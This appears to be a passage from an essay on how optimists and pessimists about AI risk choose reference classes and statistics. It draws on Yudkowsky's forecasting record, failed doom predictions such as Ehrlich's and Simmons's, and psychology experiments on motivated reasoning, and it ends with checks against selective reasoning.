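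He made the same objection in 2005 to putting any date on AI, early or late. This is the best evidence that he didn't invent the objection to dismiss a forecast he thought too late.

Still, the class has only a few members, which is weak support for "never," and a forecast for 2050 cannot have failed by 2021. Yudkowsky also uses reference classes more freely when they help him. He ended the 2010 post with a joking warning about "the wider reference class" of people who tell others to stop gathering arguments. He did not list any cases, though he had criticized other people's reference classes for the same omission.

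*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, without clearly learning from the apparent mistakes. Those predictions came from the same person and concerned related subjects, so they resemble his present forecast at least as closely as Moravec's forecast resembles Cotra's. If the failure of older biological forecasts counts against Cotra, Yudkowsky's own failures should also count against him.

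Yudkowsky could answer that he has since changed his methods, but so had Cotra, whose model was much more careful than Moravec's. A fair count would also include the predictions he got right. The post weighs his record against two reasons to defer to him, that he has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone and that he came up with many of the original arguments. Its writer later said that a second version should either drop the claim about how far to defer to him or defend it more explicitly. Yudkowsky's record is a reason to trust his confidence less, but it doesn't weaken the 20-watt argument.

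### Trends in capability and failed predictions of doom

Many pessimists expect very capable AI soon because progress has been steady. In 2025, METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. The scenario *AI 2027* relied partly on that trend. The same pessimists usually give little weight to the long record of failed predictions of doom.

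A commenter on taw's 2009 post wrote that if the class is "science-y Doomsday predictors", then they are almost certainly wrong, and gave as examples Paul Ehrlich and Matt Simmons, a banker who warned that the world's oil supply was about to peak. Someone replied that journalists had taken these people seriously but scientists in general had not. This would be a fair way to narrow the class if the person who replied would also leave out warnings that came true without wide scientific support.

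The pessimist can point out that a capability trend meets the conditions under which outside views have worked. It has many data points from much the same process, and people find out within months whether the next one fits the trend. Predictions of doom come from unrelated fields and often cannot be checked for decades. Someone could draw the same distinction even if the capability trend were flat and past predictions of doom had usually been right, though they would then have to give up the forecast of very capable AI.

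However, Ehrlich and Simmons were extrapolating trends too. Simmons bet in 2005, when oil prices were rising, that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010. It averaged about $80. Ehrlich started from the growth of the world's population, which continued, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion now. He was wrong to think famine would follow, as farmers grew far more food.

Ehrlich's case suggests a way to use both records. Pessimists can rely on capability trends to predict capability, for as long as the trends hold. The failed predictions are a reason for caution about the step from capability to catastrophe, because people who correctly foresaw growth have been wrong about its consequences. A pessimist who cites a steep capability trend as evidence of doom has not justified that step. Optimists are also wrong to cite Ehrlich as evidence that AI will stop improving,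 since the population growth he worried about continued.

### Experiments on convenient statistics

Psychologists have tested whether people judge statistics by whether they agree with the conclusion. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. For half of the students, the researchers swapped which method produced which result. Students on both sides found the study that supported their view more convincing, whichever method it used.

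This almost exactly fits the test for selective appeal. The students could give reasons for preferring one method, but when the results were swapped, other students with the same opinions gave reasons for preferring the other method.

Van Boven, Ramos and colleagues (2019), in *It Depends*, studied something closer to a base rate. They asked people about policies such as banning assault weapons in the United States and restricting Muslim immigration, each of which involves two percentages that people easily confuse. For the assault weapons ban, one is the share of mass shootings that involve assault weapons, which may be high. The other is the share of assault weapons used in mass shootings, which is tiny. Supporters of a ban thought the first percentage was more important, and opponents thought the second was. The pattern appeared both for policies popular on the left and for those popular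 on the right. Asking people to think like an unbiased expert reduced the difference but did not remove it.

People could make the same switch when they discuss warnings about technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 200 serious warnings in a century and 20 came true, while five other disasters came without warning. A pessimist could correctly say that people had warned of 80 percent of the disasters, and an optimist could correctly say that only 10 percent of the warnings came true. Someone judging how likely a new warning is to come true should start from the 10 percent, but someone deciding whether to ignore warnings altogether should know that this would mean missing most of the disasters.

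Being good with numbers may not help. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. For some, it showed whether a skin cream helped with a rash:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm, because 75 percent of the people who used it got better, compared with 84 percent of those who did not. It looks effective because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer favoured gun control in one version of the handgun table and counted against it in the other.

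People were more likely to get the gun question right when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among those weak at maths and about 45 points among those good at it. The numerate participants seem to have done the full calculation mainly when the quick answer was unwelcome. Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results on whether numerate people are more biased.

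These results don't prove that the participants were irrational, since someone with good grounds for a belief may sensibly check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. The trouble is that people on both sides do this and then count the statistics that survive as new support for their views.

None of these experiments involved people arguing about AI. The participants were judging policies they knew from the news, and most had not spent years on the subject. A researcher could run a similar study on AI by describing an invented set of past technologies to optimists and pessimists and asking how relevant it is. Only whether the numbers suggest safety or danger would vary. Without such a study, we can only guess how much of this bias there is in either camp.

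### Checks for readers and writers

A forecaster can choose the reference class before seeing its rate. Kahneman's curriculum team did this more or less by accident, because he asked Fox about other teams before anyone had thought about how those teams did. Someone studying warnings about technology could take every new technology that one newspaper covered in a given decade, and only then look up what became of each.

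This check does little for the best-known comparisons, because everyone already knows that no technology has ended civilisation and that the mammoths died out. Someone with no stake in the question could write the rule for which cases to include. That would help, but they would probably know the famous outcomes too, and even an honestly chosen class can be irrelevant.

Writers can list the reference classes they rejected and explain why. Freitas-Groff did something like this when he explained why he had left out other human species and how that had changed his weights. A reader who disagrees with a rejection can then redo the calculation. But the list can't include classes the writer never thought of, and a writer can pad it with silly ones to make a favourite look reasonable. The writer may also have come up with the stated reasons only after making the decision.

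Readers can test for selective use by applying the same rule to a case with the opposite conclusion. An optimist might say we should ignore warnings from AI companies because they profit from making their products sound powerful. The same rule would discount reassurance from anyone who profits from AI, including Andreessen, who invests in it. A pessimist who says we should listen to the people who understand the technology best has to listen to Yann LeCun as well.

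An experiment supports this last check. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) repeated the death penalty study with two kinds of advice. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no real difference. Most of the bias disappeared when people were told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had gone against them.

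Even so, someone can apply one rule to every case and be wrong every time. A person who always expects a steep recent trend to continue would have bet alongside Simmons in 2005 and lost. The check also requires a second case comparable to the first, and people who disagree about whether AI resembles electricity or a rival species may also disagree about whether the two cases are comparable.
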